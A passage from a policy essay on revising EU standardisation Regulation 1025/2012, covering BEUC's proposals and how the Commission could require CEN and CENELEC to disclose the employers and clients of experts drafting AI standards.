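Many of the Commission's answers to the Ombudsman rest on Regulation 1025/2012, which treats the standards bodies as private organisations with their own rules. The Commission has now proposed to replace this regulation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal in October on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the law changes.

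Legislators could use the replacement to settle matters on which the Ombudsman could only make suggestions. They could require standards bodies to publish members' employers and clients. They could also state whether free access extends to international texts that a listed standard incorporates. BEUC wants them to go further and keep definitions of ethical values and fundamental rights out of standards altogether. It also wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of proposed laws, to check that new product laws don't delegate law-making to standards bodies.

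BEUC's principle is right about limits, such as how much worse a tool may treat one group than another. But applied strictly, it could also stop a committee from deciding how to measure the difference. Committees should be able to specify measurements and disclosures, but they should leave the limits to legislators, courts and, where the law allows, regulators.

A new regulation will almost certainly come too late for the first set of AI standards. The Commission could act sooner by changing its request to CEN and CENELEC when it extends it, which it will probably have to do early in 2027. The request already requires a report every six months on how well different interests are represented. The new version could ask for those reports to be public and to include each expert's employer and, for consultants, the clients they represent. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would have to do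 so openly.
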